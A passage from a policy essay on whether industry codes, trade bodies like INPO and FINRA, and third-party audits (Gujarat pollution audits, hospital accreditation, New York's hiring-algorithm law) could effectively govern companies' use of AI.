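Preventing accidents is partly in a company's own interest. An explosion wrecks its equipment, injures its workers and stops production. In Barnett and King's data, an accident that killed an employee cost the company responsible an extra 2.6% of its market value. But a company may lack the know-how to prevent accidents, which an association can supply.

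Pollution within legal limits mostly harms people outside the company. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who suffer directly when they overfish. A chemical company suffers from its pollution only if the public finds out and objects, so its trade association can help it as much by changing public opinion as by reducing pollution.

The explanation can account for a code that fails to reduce pollution, but not for one that increases it, unless members also used the code as cover to do less than before. The companies also faced some consequences for polluting, since they were regulated and had to report their releases, and something made the whole industry cut its emissions by nearly half. The contrast may also come partly from the data. King and Lenox raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully than outsiders, which would make members look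 dirtier. Explosions are harder to leave out of a report.

Certification is a harder test of this explanation. If companies neglect pollution because it costs them little, outside checks should have made the most difference there, but Vidovic and colleagues found that they made none. The explanation holds only if the audits were too weak to change companies' incentives, which may be true but is an extra assumption. It still seems more plausible than the alternatives, mainly because it fits the previous section's arithmetic, which predicts that an insurer that bore enough of the harm itself would keep its review without being forced to.

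If it is right, a code on AI should work better for some harms than for others.

- A bank's AI agent sends the bank's own money to a thief. The bank bears nearly all the loss, as Binance did, so it should welcome an association's advice on permissions and mostly follow it.
- A hospital's AI misses a tumour on a scan. The hospital may face a lawsuit, but many patients will never learn that an earlier diagnosis was possible. This case falls somewhere in between.
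- An insurer's AI wrongly refuses a claim and the patient doesn't appeal. The insurer saves money, and a code without penalties would probably change little.

This implies that goodwill codes work best where companies already have the most reason to behave well. Such codes can still help. Chemical companies had strong reasons to avoid explosions before 1989, and membership still seems to have prevented some. But a drop in runaway agents would be very little evidence that an association's code also reduces wrongful refusals.

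It would also be harder to find out whether an AI code had changed what members do. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because it relied on elaborate public reporting rules in one of the most measured industries in the country. A researcher studying hospitals' or insurers' use of AI would need something like the toxic-release reports, with members and non-members answering the same questions every year.

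### Loot boxes

The British video games industry is a more recent case, and the harm comes from software. A loot box is an item that players buy with real money, directly or through a game's own currency, without knowing what is inside. Critics compare loot boxes to gambling and worry about children's spending. In 2022 the UK government's *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* said it would be premature to legislate before the industry had tried to improve its own protections. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them.

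In *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (2025), Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies video games, and Mie Lange Lund checked whether companies followed three of the UK industry's loot box principles. They examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in January 2024 and again in July 2024, when the one-year implementation period ended. They played each game for up to an hour to look for loot boxes and test compliance. Before collecting data, they set 80% as the lowest satisfactory compliance rate.

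| Games with loot boxes that… | January 2024 sample | July 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|
| asked for a parent's consent before a child could buy | 0% | 0% |
| disclosed loot boxes on their App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| gave the odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| gave the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The zero in the first row leaves out games that turned away anyone who admitted to being under 18. Counting all of those games as compliant, even if a child could easily lie about their age, raises the July figure to 12.5%. The fall in the last row means little because it is only from eleven games to seven, and some of the games had changed. The increase in the second row looks more real, but all of those disclosures appeared only after the player tapped "more". Xiao and Lund attribute at least some of the improvement to enforcement that Xiao had prompted in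 other countries, such as Ireland and the Netherlands.

This study has no comparison group, so it measures compliance with the code, not the code's effect. But a rule that almost nobody follows can't have changed much of what members do, so the weaker design is good enough here.

Ukie said in 2023 that companies ignoring the principles could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*. In June 2024, Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and the government a list of 81 games that were breaking the two disclosure rules, which other regulations already imposed. All of them remained on sale after the July deadline. When the study came out, Ukie said that it was "not a regulator" and had no formal enforcement powers.

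Only two games in the first sample followed both disclosure rules. The UK's advertising regulator had earlier censured their makers, Electronic Arts and Hutch Games, for failing to disclose loot boxes, in Hutch's case after a complaint from Xiao. Both companies had also sat on the working group that designed the principles, but the regulator's rulings seem a more likely reason for their compliance than having helped to write the rules.

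Figueiredo (2025), in *UK gaming sector pushes back against study criticizing loot box use*, reports that Ukie rejected the findings on 30 May 2025. Ukie complained of a narrow sample, a single platform and a lack of peer review. The last complaint is wrong, because reviewers approved the method before Xiao and Lund collected their data, and Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) then evaluated the finished manuscript.

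Ukie's objection that the study overlooked parental controls on phones and consoles is stronger. A parent who has set a phone to require approval for every purchase has arguably met the aim of the consent rule, even if the game has no consent step of its own. But the objection doesn't apply to the disclosure figures, because parental controls don't show the odds that a game leaves out.

The loot-box results fit the interpretation about who is harmed. The company keeps the revenue from a child's purchase, and the family bears most of the harm. The easiest measure, adding a sentence to a store page, became slightly more common, but asking a parent first, which would interrupt a sale, did not.

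Legal requirements have worked better than private rules in one case, but not in another. GamesIndustry.biz's *How should the UK video game industry self-regulate loot boxes?* cites earlier research finding that 64% of iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed odds in the UK, where Apple's rules required it, compared with 95.6% in China, where the law required it, though many of the Chinese disclosures were hard to find. Belgium applied its gambling law to ban paid loot boxes in 2018, yet Xiao found in 2022 that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them. The ban achieved little because the regulator lacked the staff to enforce it.

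The UK government has since reached a milder version of Xiao and Lund's conclusion. In DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), published on 4 December, the department responsible for the industry said that research it commissioned had found the protections "not fully effective". According to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026), the researchers played 20 popular games, and two of the eight mobile games with paid loot boxes gave the odds for every box the researchers found. Eight games is a tiny sample, and the research is not fully independent confirmation because Xiao was a paid consultant on it. The research also found that about a third of parents had never heard of loot boxes, although most knew that they could require approval for purchases.

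Ukie has agreed to lead a new four-point plan. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*, reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress lags. One of the four points is monitoring and reporting. If companies have to report how many loot boxes children bought and how many of those purchases a parent approved, the next evaluation will not need to rely on researchers playing each game for an hour.

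## When has an industry body been able to discipline its own members?

Ukie said it had no power to punish companies that ignored its loot box principles, and the American Chemistry Council expelled nobody in the first decade of Responsible Care. Two other American industry bodies have much more control over their members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects the country's nuclear power plants, although the law doesn't require utilities to join. FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, can fine a firm or put it out of business. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, offshore oil companies could have created a body like INPO, but they set up a safety centre inside their own lobby group instead.

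INPO and FINRA get little of their power from membership alone. INPO relies heavily on insurers and the nuclear regulator, and FINRA relies on a law that makes brokers join.

### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the owners of America's other reactors set up INPO in response. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says they built it on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear power company. Their worry seems justified, since the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan spurred Germany to phase out nuclear power.

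The utilities also had a more direct financial reason. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Devanney argues in an opinion piece, *Why is INPO far more effective*, that the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring one another. This arrangement gives each utility a good reason to pay somebody to watch the others, though it would not by itself make any utility more careful, since its rivals would pay part of the bill for its mistakes.

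The system works roughly as follows.

1. The utility joins. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so nobody can complain that a competitor has escaped inspection.
2. INPO monitors the plant's operating data continuously and periodically sends a team to the site. The teams draw on experienced plant operators, who know where problems tend to be.
3. INPO rates the plant and discloses the rating to the chief executives of the other utilities. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face a room of people who might end up paying for it.
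4. Insurers look at how the plant measures up. Camacho reports that INPO's practices are a key reference for insurers deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney goes further and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
5. If all this fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order the reactor to shut down.

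The third step is an organised version of the shame that King and Lenox thought might make a code work without penalties. Unlike an association that relies on shame alone, INPO has inspectors who can find out what is happening at a plant, and an executive who doesn't mind the embarrassment still has to deal with the insurers.

INPO isn't independent of the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's members elect its board, which at the time of the report consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. That is much like a trade association's board. But INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, so its staff don't have to defend the industry in public while criticising it in private.

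The NRC relies on INPO for some of its own work. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the regulator had in effect delegated to INPO some of its authority over operations and maintenance training. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Ninth National Report* (2022), which describes American nuclear safety for other governments to review.

### Has INPO made reactors safer?

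Camacho notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but this is limited evidence of how safe the industry is. Roughly 100 reactors have run for most of that time, for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 3,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of seeing none would still be about 22%. The record is enough to rule out a very dangerous industry, but not to distinguish an annual risk of one in 3,000 per reactor from one in 30,000.

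Researchers also can't compare members with outsiders, as they did for chemical companies, because every utility joined. After 1979, several things changed at once for the whole industry. The NRC tightened its own rules, and utilities had just watched a competitor lose a reactor, which might have made them more careful even without inspectors.

In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's strategy chief, Jeff Place, gives "the bulk of the credit" to the teams at the utilities. He names INPO as one contributor among several, alongside a research institute, the lobby group and an insurer.

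Unplanned shutdowns are more useful than accidents for measuring INPO's effect, because they happen often enough to count. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's influence on the country's reactors and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Fewer unplanned shutdowns are a good sign, because each one means that something has gone wrong, but a plant that rarely stops unexpectedly is not necessarily safe. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about how the plants would have run without INPO.

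Nuclear operators also gain from much of what INPO asks them to do. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, and the plant's owner presumably bears nearly all of it. If INPO's advice prevented one shutdown a year, a utility could spend several million dollars following it and still save money. Its incentives are therefore closer to those of the chemical plants that had fewer explosions under Responsible Care than to those of an insurer that saves money on wrongful refusals.

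The strongest testimony for INPO comes from the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh. He told Camacho that INPO makes today's safety possible, and he called its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh is well placed to judge, but he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections, which gives him a reason to praise INPO.

INPO probably improved safety, though nobody seems able to say by how much. We can be more confident that it has kept all the utilities in a demanding inspection system for more than four decades, which none of the trade associations described so far has managed.

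### Why newcomers hesitate to join

INPO's hold over established utilities doesn't automatically extend to new companies. In April 2026, nine companies were in a federal pilot programme for new types of reactor, and Camacho found that only one, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company understood how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

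Morris's explanation is that the reactor start-ups are businesses and question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. They haven't seen INPO reduce anybody's shutdowns, so it looks to them like more red tape. Some of their doubts are reasonable, since INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors. But whether or not a start-up has joined, a meltdown at its reactor would frighten the public about everyone else's.

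The advanced reactor companies that have held out may still join INPO. TerraPower became the first to join in July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Most of the others are years from selling electricity, and they may find membership more attractive once they need insurance for a working reactor.

The NRC's planned inspection cuts are more worrying. If utilities cooperate with INPO partly because they fear the NRC, a weaker NRC could weaken INPO too. It would then be a mistake to treat INPO's success as a reason for less NRC oversight.

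### What the oil industry did after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and the commission estimated the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars.

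The commission's staff wanted the oil industry to have its own version of INPO. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that they proposed an independent safety group that would audit companies and reward or sanction them. They did not want a lobbying group to run it, and gave the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, as an example. According to notes on the staff's presentation posted by Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about offshore safety, the body "cannot be the American Petroleum Institute". The staff still wanted the industry to run the body, with chief executives and company boards leading it as they do at INPO.

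The history of offshore rules explains the objection. *API is compromised says deepwater report*, by the campaign group Oil Change International, quotes the commission's account of the 1990s. The offshore regulator was considering new safety rules in late 1991 when API asked it to wait so that API could write its own standard. The regulator agreed and spent two years helping. API's 1993 document was only a recommended practice, left out a key element of standard safety management, and did not cover drilling rigs. The government announced a mandatory rule only after Deepwater Horizon, nearly two decades after API's request.

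API did not accept that the whole industry had a problem. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes API's Erik Milito criticising the commission for "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one incident. INPO was founded on nearly the opposite premise. The nuclear utilities assumed that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident and tried to prevent the next one, whereas API argued that the public shouldn't blame the whole industry. Milito may have been right about how careful most drillers were, but they had still suffered for BP's mistake, because the government suspended deepwater drilling for everyone after the spill.

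In March 2011, API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety. SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety* reports that API and its members fund the centre, and that some analysts doubted it could stay objective. Its first executive director had spent 40 years at Shell.

By contrast, Bud's Offshore Energy's *API to establish offshore safety center* (2011) welcomed the centre's link to the part of API that writes technical standards, and its location in Houston rather than Washington. This view has some merit, because API's standards staff knew the equipment and an entirely new organisation would have had to recruit people like them. The same page also warned against letting large companies and association insiders dominate the centre.

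Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations*, which announced a 2016 report, urged the industry to carry out the commission's recommendation and suggested making the centre independent of API. The American Petroleum Institute (2020) wrote that the industry had formed the centre to help improve its safety performance.

The centre's work includes audits of safety management, and it may well have made drilling safer by spreading good practice. But drillers can ignore it more easily than nuclear operators can ignore INPO. Drillers don't share their rivals' accident bills under anything like the Price-Anderson Act, so they have less reason to insist that their rivals join. And if the centre harshly criticised a large member, it would be criticising one of the companies that pay for API's lobbying.

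### How FINRA disciplines stockbrokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that brokerage firms dealing with the American public generally have to join. It writes rules for these firms, examines them, registers their staff and punishes breaches of its own rules and of federal securities law (FINRA, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for its rules, and a firm or broker that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC.

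In the example of the ten health insurers, a member could escape a large fine by resigning. A broker that resigned from FINRA would lose its whole business, so it pays the fine. FINRA can also bar individuals from working in the industry, which makes it harder for the people behind a bad firm to start another.

The fines may still be too small. Global Relay's *FINRA modernizes oversight* reports that Ally Invest Securities agreed to a censure and an $850,000 fine for recordkeeping and supervision failures. A fine of that size would not deter a firm that could save $4m a year by skimping on supervision, even if FINRA caught it every time. The threat of expulsion might deter it, if the firm believed that FINRA would eventually carry it out.

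In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had power over Eric Smith, the founder and majority owner of a brokerage company, even though he had never registered with FINRA (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). This matters for AI because an owner who orders staff to deploy an unsafe system may never have registered as a broker. But the court also raised doubts about whether the SEC and FINRA can decide such cases themselves, without a jury. If judges eventually require juries, discipline will become slower and more expensive.

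Firms also complain about FINRA's methods. An outside review of its enforcement recommended letting firms challenge some of FINRA's demands for information before a neutral decision-maker, according to Morrison Foerster's *FINRA Enforcement Review Recommends Greater Process, Transparency, and Proportionality*. The review did not call for less enforcement. Trade associations rarely face such criticism because their members can ignore their demands.

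### What FINRA asks of brokers that use AI

FINRA says in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that its existing rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI. It has not written a separate rulebook for AI. The most important of the existing rules is Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a "reasonably designed" system of supervision suited to its business. FINRA suggests that firms using AI in that supervision address the model's reliability and accuracy in their procedures.

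If a broker let an AI agent place trades for customers and the agent started buying shares they had never agreed to, FINRA could act without a rule specific to AI agents. It could ask who had authority to stop the agent, what limits the firm had set and whether anyone was reading the records. If the answers were poor, the firm might have broken Rule 3110, just as if it had failed to supervise a human trader.

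FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the results. For agents, it suggests considering how to monitor their access to systems, where a person should be involved and how to restrict what they can do. These are much the same decisions that went wrong at Binance. But FINRA tells firms only that they "may want to consider" such measures. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post about agents at member firms by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

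Rule 3110 therefore sets a flexible standard backed by a real penalty. As under many trade-association codes, a firm first judges what is appropriate, but a FINRA examiner can reject that judgement. A firm may not learn what counts as reasonable until it faces discipline, and FINRA's guidance describes no disciplinary case over AI that would help firms know in advance.

FINRA can also more easily learn what its members are doing. Ruppert reports that its staff have spoken to many firms about AI agents as part of their routine monitoring. They found that firms were moving from discussing agents to early use, and were exploring them for writing software, detecting fraud, watching for market manipulation and executing trades. A voluntary association could ask the same questions, but its members would be freer to refuse.

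### Who should control FINRA's board?

FINRA says its board currently has 12 seats for members of the public, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. According to its *Election Notice* (2026), seven of the industry seats are reserved for firms of particular sizes, so the biggest brokers can't take them all.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the new board would have between 13 and 20 members, and that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. A board of 13 could have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive. Leaving out the chief executive, the public share of seats would fall from about 55% to between 41.7% and 47.4%.

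The public majority goes back to a scandal over the regulation of the Nasdaq stock market. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the market properly, and that Nasdaq's dealers had undue influence over how the predecessor regulated them. The SEC ordered 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public and non-industry representation. FINRA has to ask separately for relief from that undertaking.

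FINRA's main argument for putting more industry members on its board is that it no longer regulates a market it owns, because its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that professional staff control enforcement decisions, independent panels hear cases and the SEC still supervises everything it does. FINRA thinks such a board would understand the business better and represent a wider range of firms. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

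The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, a bar association of lawyers who represent investors, had already argued that the public majority on FINRA's board is a check on the risk that FINRA will "behave like a cartel" and put the industry ahead of the public. Mondo Visione reports that PIABA also told Congress in 2026 that it was concerned about the board's independence and FINRA's treatment of investors. PIABA's members earn their living by bringing claims against brokers, so they are not neutral either.

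The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, made a different complaint in its comments on an earlier FINRA plan to collect customer data. It argued that FINRA was not truly accountable to the public, the industry or the government, and described most of the board as only "purportedly" representing the public. If that is right, the public majority may have achieved less than PIABA hopes, and losing it would matter less.

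The sale of Nasdaq addresses only some of the 1996 findings. The dealers had also influenced how their regulator treated them, and brokers would still like that influence whether or not FINRA owns a stock market. The proposed change to the nominating committee looks more troubling than the loss of one or two seats. The board now appoints public governors from candidates the committee nominates. The proposal would allow an industry majority on both bodies, so brokers could end up choosing the governors who are supposed to represent the public.

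The SEC could still reject FINRA's rules or overturn its decisions, so even an industry-run FINRA would be far more constrained than a trade association. But the SEC is unlikely to notice everything FINRA decides not to do. If FINRA's board quietly chose vague guidance on AI agents over strict rules, the SEC would have little to overturn.

### What AI-adopting sectors usually lack

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | FINRA |
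|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, but every nuclear utility belongs | Voluntary | Compulsory for most brokerage firms |
| Inspection | Site visits and continuous monitoring of data | Audits of safety management | Examinations, market surveillance and demands for records |
| Penalty | Embarrassment before fellow executives; trouble with insurance | At most, loss of membership | Fines, censure, bars and expulsion |
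| Public backstop | The NRC can shut a reactor | Federal safety rules apply to drillers regardless of membership | The SEC supervises FINRA and hears appeals |
| Independence from lobbying | Separate from the lobby group, though utility executives sit on the board | Created and funded by the main lobby group | Separate from the lobby groups; public majority on the board, for now |

Hospitals, health insurers and film studios can all operate without belonging to their trade associations. They also don't pay one another's bills when AI causes harm, so they have less reason than nuclear utilities to pay for tough inspectors and give them access.

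AI use would also be harder to inspect than nuclear reactors. Inspectors know where every reactor is, but a hospital may have dozens of AI tools in different departments, including some its managers don't know about. There is also no agreed count of AI failures comparable to the count of emergency reactor shutdowns, which are difficult to hide.

Public regulators are the feature these sectors are most likely to have already. Banks come closest to the nuclear model because government examiners visit them regularly, though the banks' own AI framework is voluntary. Examiners could treat a bank's failure to follow that framework as a warning sign, much as insurers use INPO's practices as a reference. Health insurers have regulators too, but the associations behind their pledge on prior authorization also lobby for them. The associations could hand the checking to a separate body without a new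 law, but compulsory membership or a shared liability scheme would require one.

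## Can audits arranged by an industry be trusted?

The American chemical industry made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but researchers detected no benefit to members' pollution or accident records. One possible reason is that the company under inspection chooses and pays the auditor, a conflict of interest that affects most auditing.

Suppose a hospital needs a yearly audit of its AI tools and two firms bid for the work. The first has a reputation for reading the logs and finding tools that nobody approved. The second spends a day with the compliance manager and usually finds everything in order. A hospital that only wants the certificate will hire the second firm, which can also charge less because the first firm's audit takes a fortnight. Even without bribery, the first firm then has to relax its standards or lose clients.

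A trade association could choose the auditors itself, so that members couldn't choose lenient ones. But the association might prefer lenient auditors too, because its board consists of the companies under inspection and it would like to tell regulators that its members comply.

### An experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court had made environmental audits compulsory in 1996. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the regulator.

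Under the original rules, plants hired their own auditors, and they reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. This happened even though the regulator could cut off the electricity of a plant that filed no audit and disqualify an auditor that filed false readings.

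The experiment covered all 473 plants due for these audits in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
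3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a number would have reason to pick one there, because the plant would pass without looking too good.

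Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the second year, 15 audit firms were working under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

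The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty.

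Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because the regulator was much more likely to penalize extreme violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. So the plants that cleaned up were the ones likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported their pollution honestly.

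The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, though their timing wasn't random. The parts also seem to depend on one another. An auditor can still profit from being known as lenient if plants aren't assigned to it at random, and it can take the higher fee and still invent the readings if there are no back-checks.

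### What carries over to AI

The same reforms could be less effective for AI audits than for pollution audits. An auditor can measure the dust in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether a bank has "appropriate human oversight" of its AI, and a back-check would not show which was wrong. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, which a trade association can't do. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have started to collude.

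A ban on AI tools holding withdrawal credentials is more like the dust limit, because a second auditor can check the same list of credentials and get the same answer. An association that wants reliable audits should therefore write rules that two auditors working independently would score the same way, even if that leaves some important things out of the audit.

### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

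Even an honest audit is of little use if it checks things that have little to do with harm. American hospitals provide some evidence on this. A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can have a state inspection or pay a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with those inspected by states. Of the 4,400 hospitals in the sample, 3,337 were accredited (2,847 by the Joint Commission) and 1,063 went through state inspection between 2014 and 2017. The study covered about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over, admitted for any of 15 common medical conditions or six surgical ones. Healthcare Dive gives the main results.

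| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, and Crist reports that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those using other accreditors.

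A gap of 0.4 points in medical deaths is four deaths per 1,000 patients, which would be a worthwhile benefit if accreditation caused it. But Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, noted that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, so money may explain some of the gap. "It doesn't have a big effect, and it really makes you worry," Jha said, in remarks that Advisory Board (2018) reprinted. The study compared two kinds of inspection, so it doesn't show that inspection is useless, but it suggests that hospitals get little extra safety from the private kind.

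Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is a fair reason to measure infections or medication errors, for example, but deaths are also a fair measure when an accreditor claims to make hospitals safer.

Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits and five found none. However, several of the studies that found fewer deaths compared hospitals that followed the accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that didn't. Well-run hospitals will tend to follow standards and have fewer deaths, whether or not the standards help. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of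 healthcare*, a 2024 study that followed hospitals before and after accreditation, found no significant overall gains and a possible increase in deaths.

### New York's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain AI and other automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. American employers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a legal warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

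Few employers seem to have posted audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audits (about 5% of the employers) and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit, which is also about 5%.

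It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. An employer without a visible audit might therefore

- use no automated hiring tool,
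- use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it,
- not know about the law,
- still be looking for an auditor,
- have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or
- have an audit and be hiding it.

An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had chosen not to use its automated tools for New York jobs, so its audit was missing because the law had changed its behavior. The same ambiguity existed in Gujarat, where roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the requirement didn't cover them.

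The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry told interviewers for a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, since a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. The city's fines for violations run from $500 to $1,500 per day, and few employers had reason to expect one. This failure differs from Gujarat's because the New York auditors may have measured honestly, while their clients decided which results to publish.

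New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller that called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

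All 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so even a perfect review would have missed any employer that had posted nothing.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, report that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all potential violations, saying that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because a department that mostly waits for complaints, and misses most of the calls, wouldn't see much evidence either way.

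WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained staff, money and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These changes should help, but more inspectors won't clarify which tools the law covers. The city has a similar difficulty with its own AI because it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

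### What an auditor of AI can check

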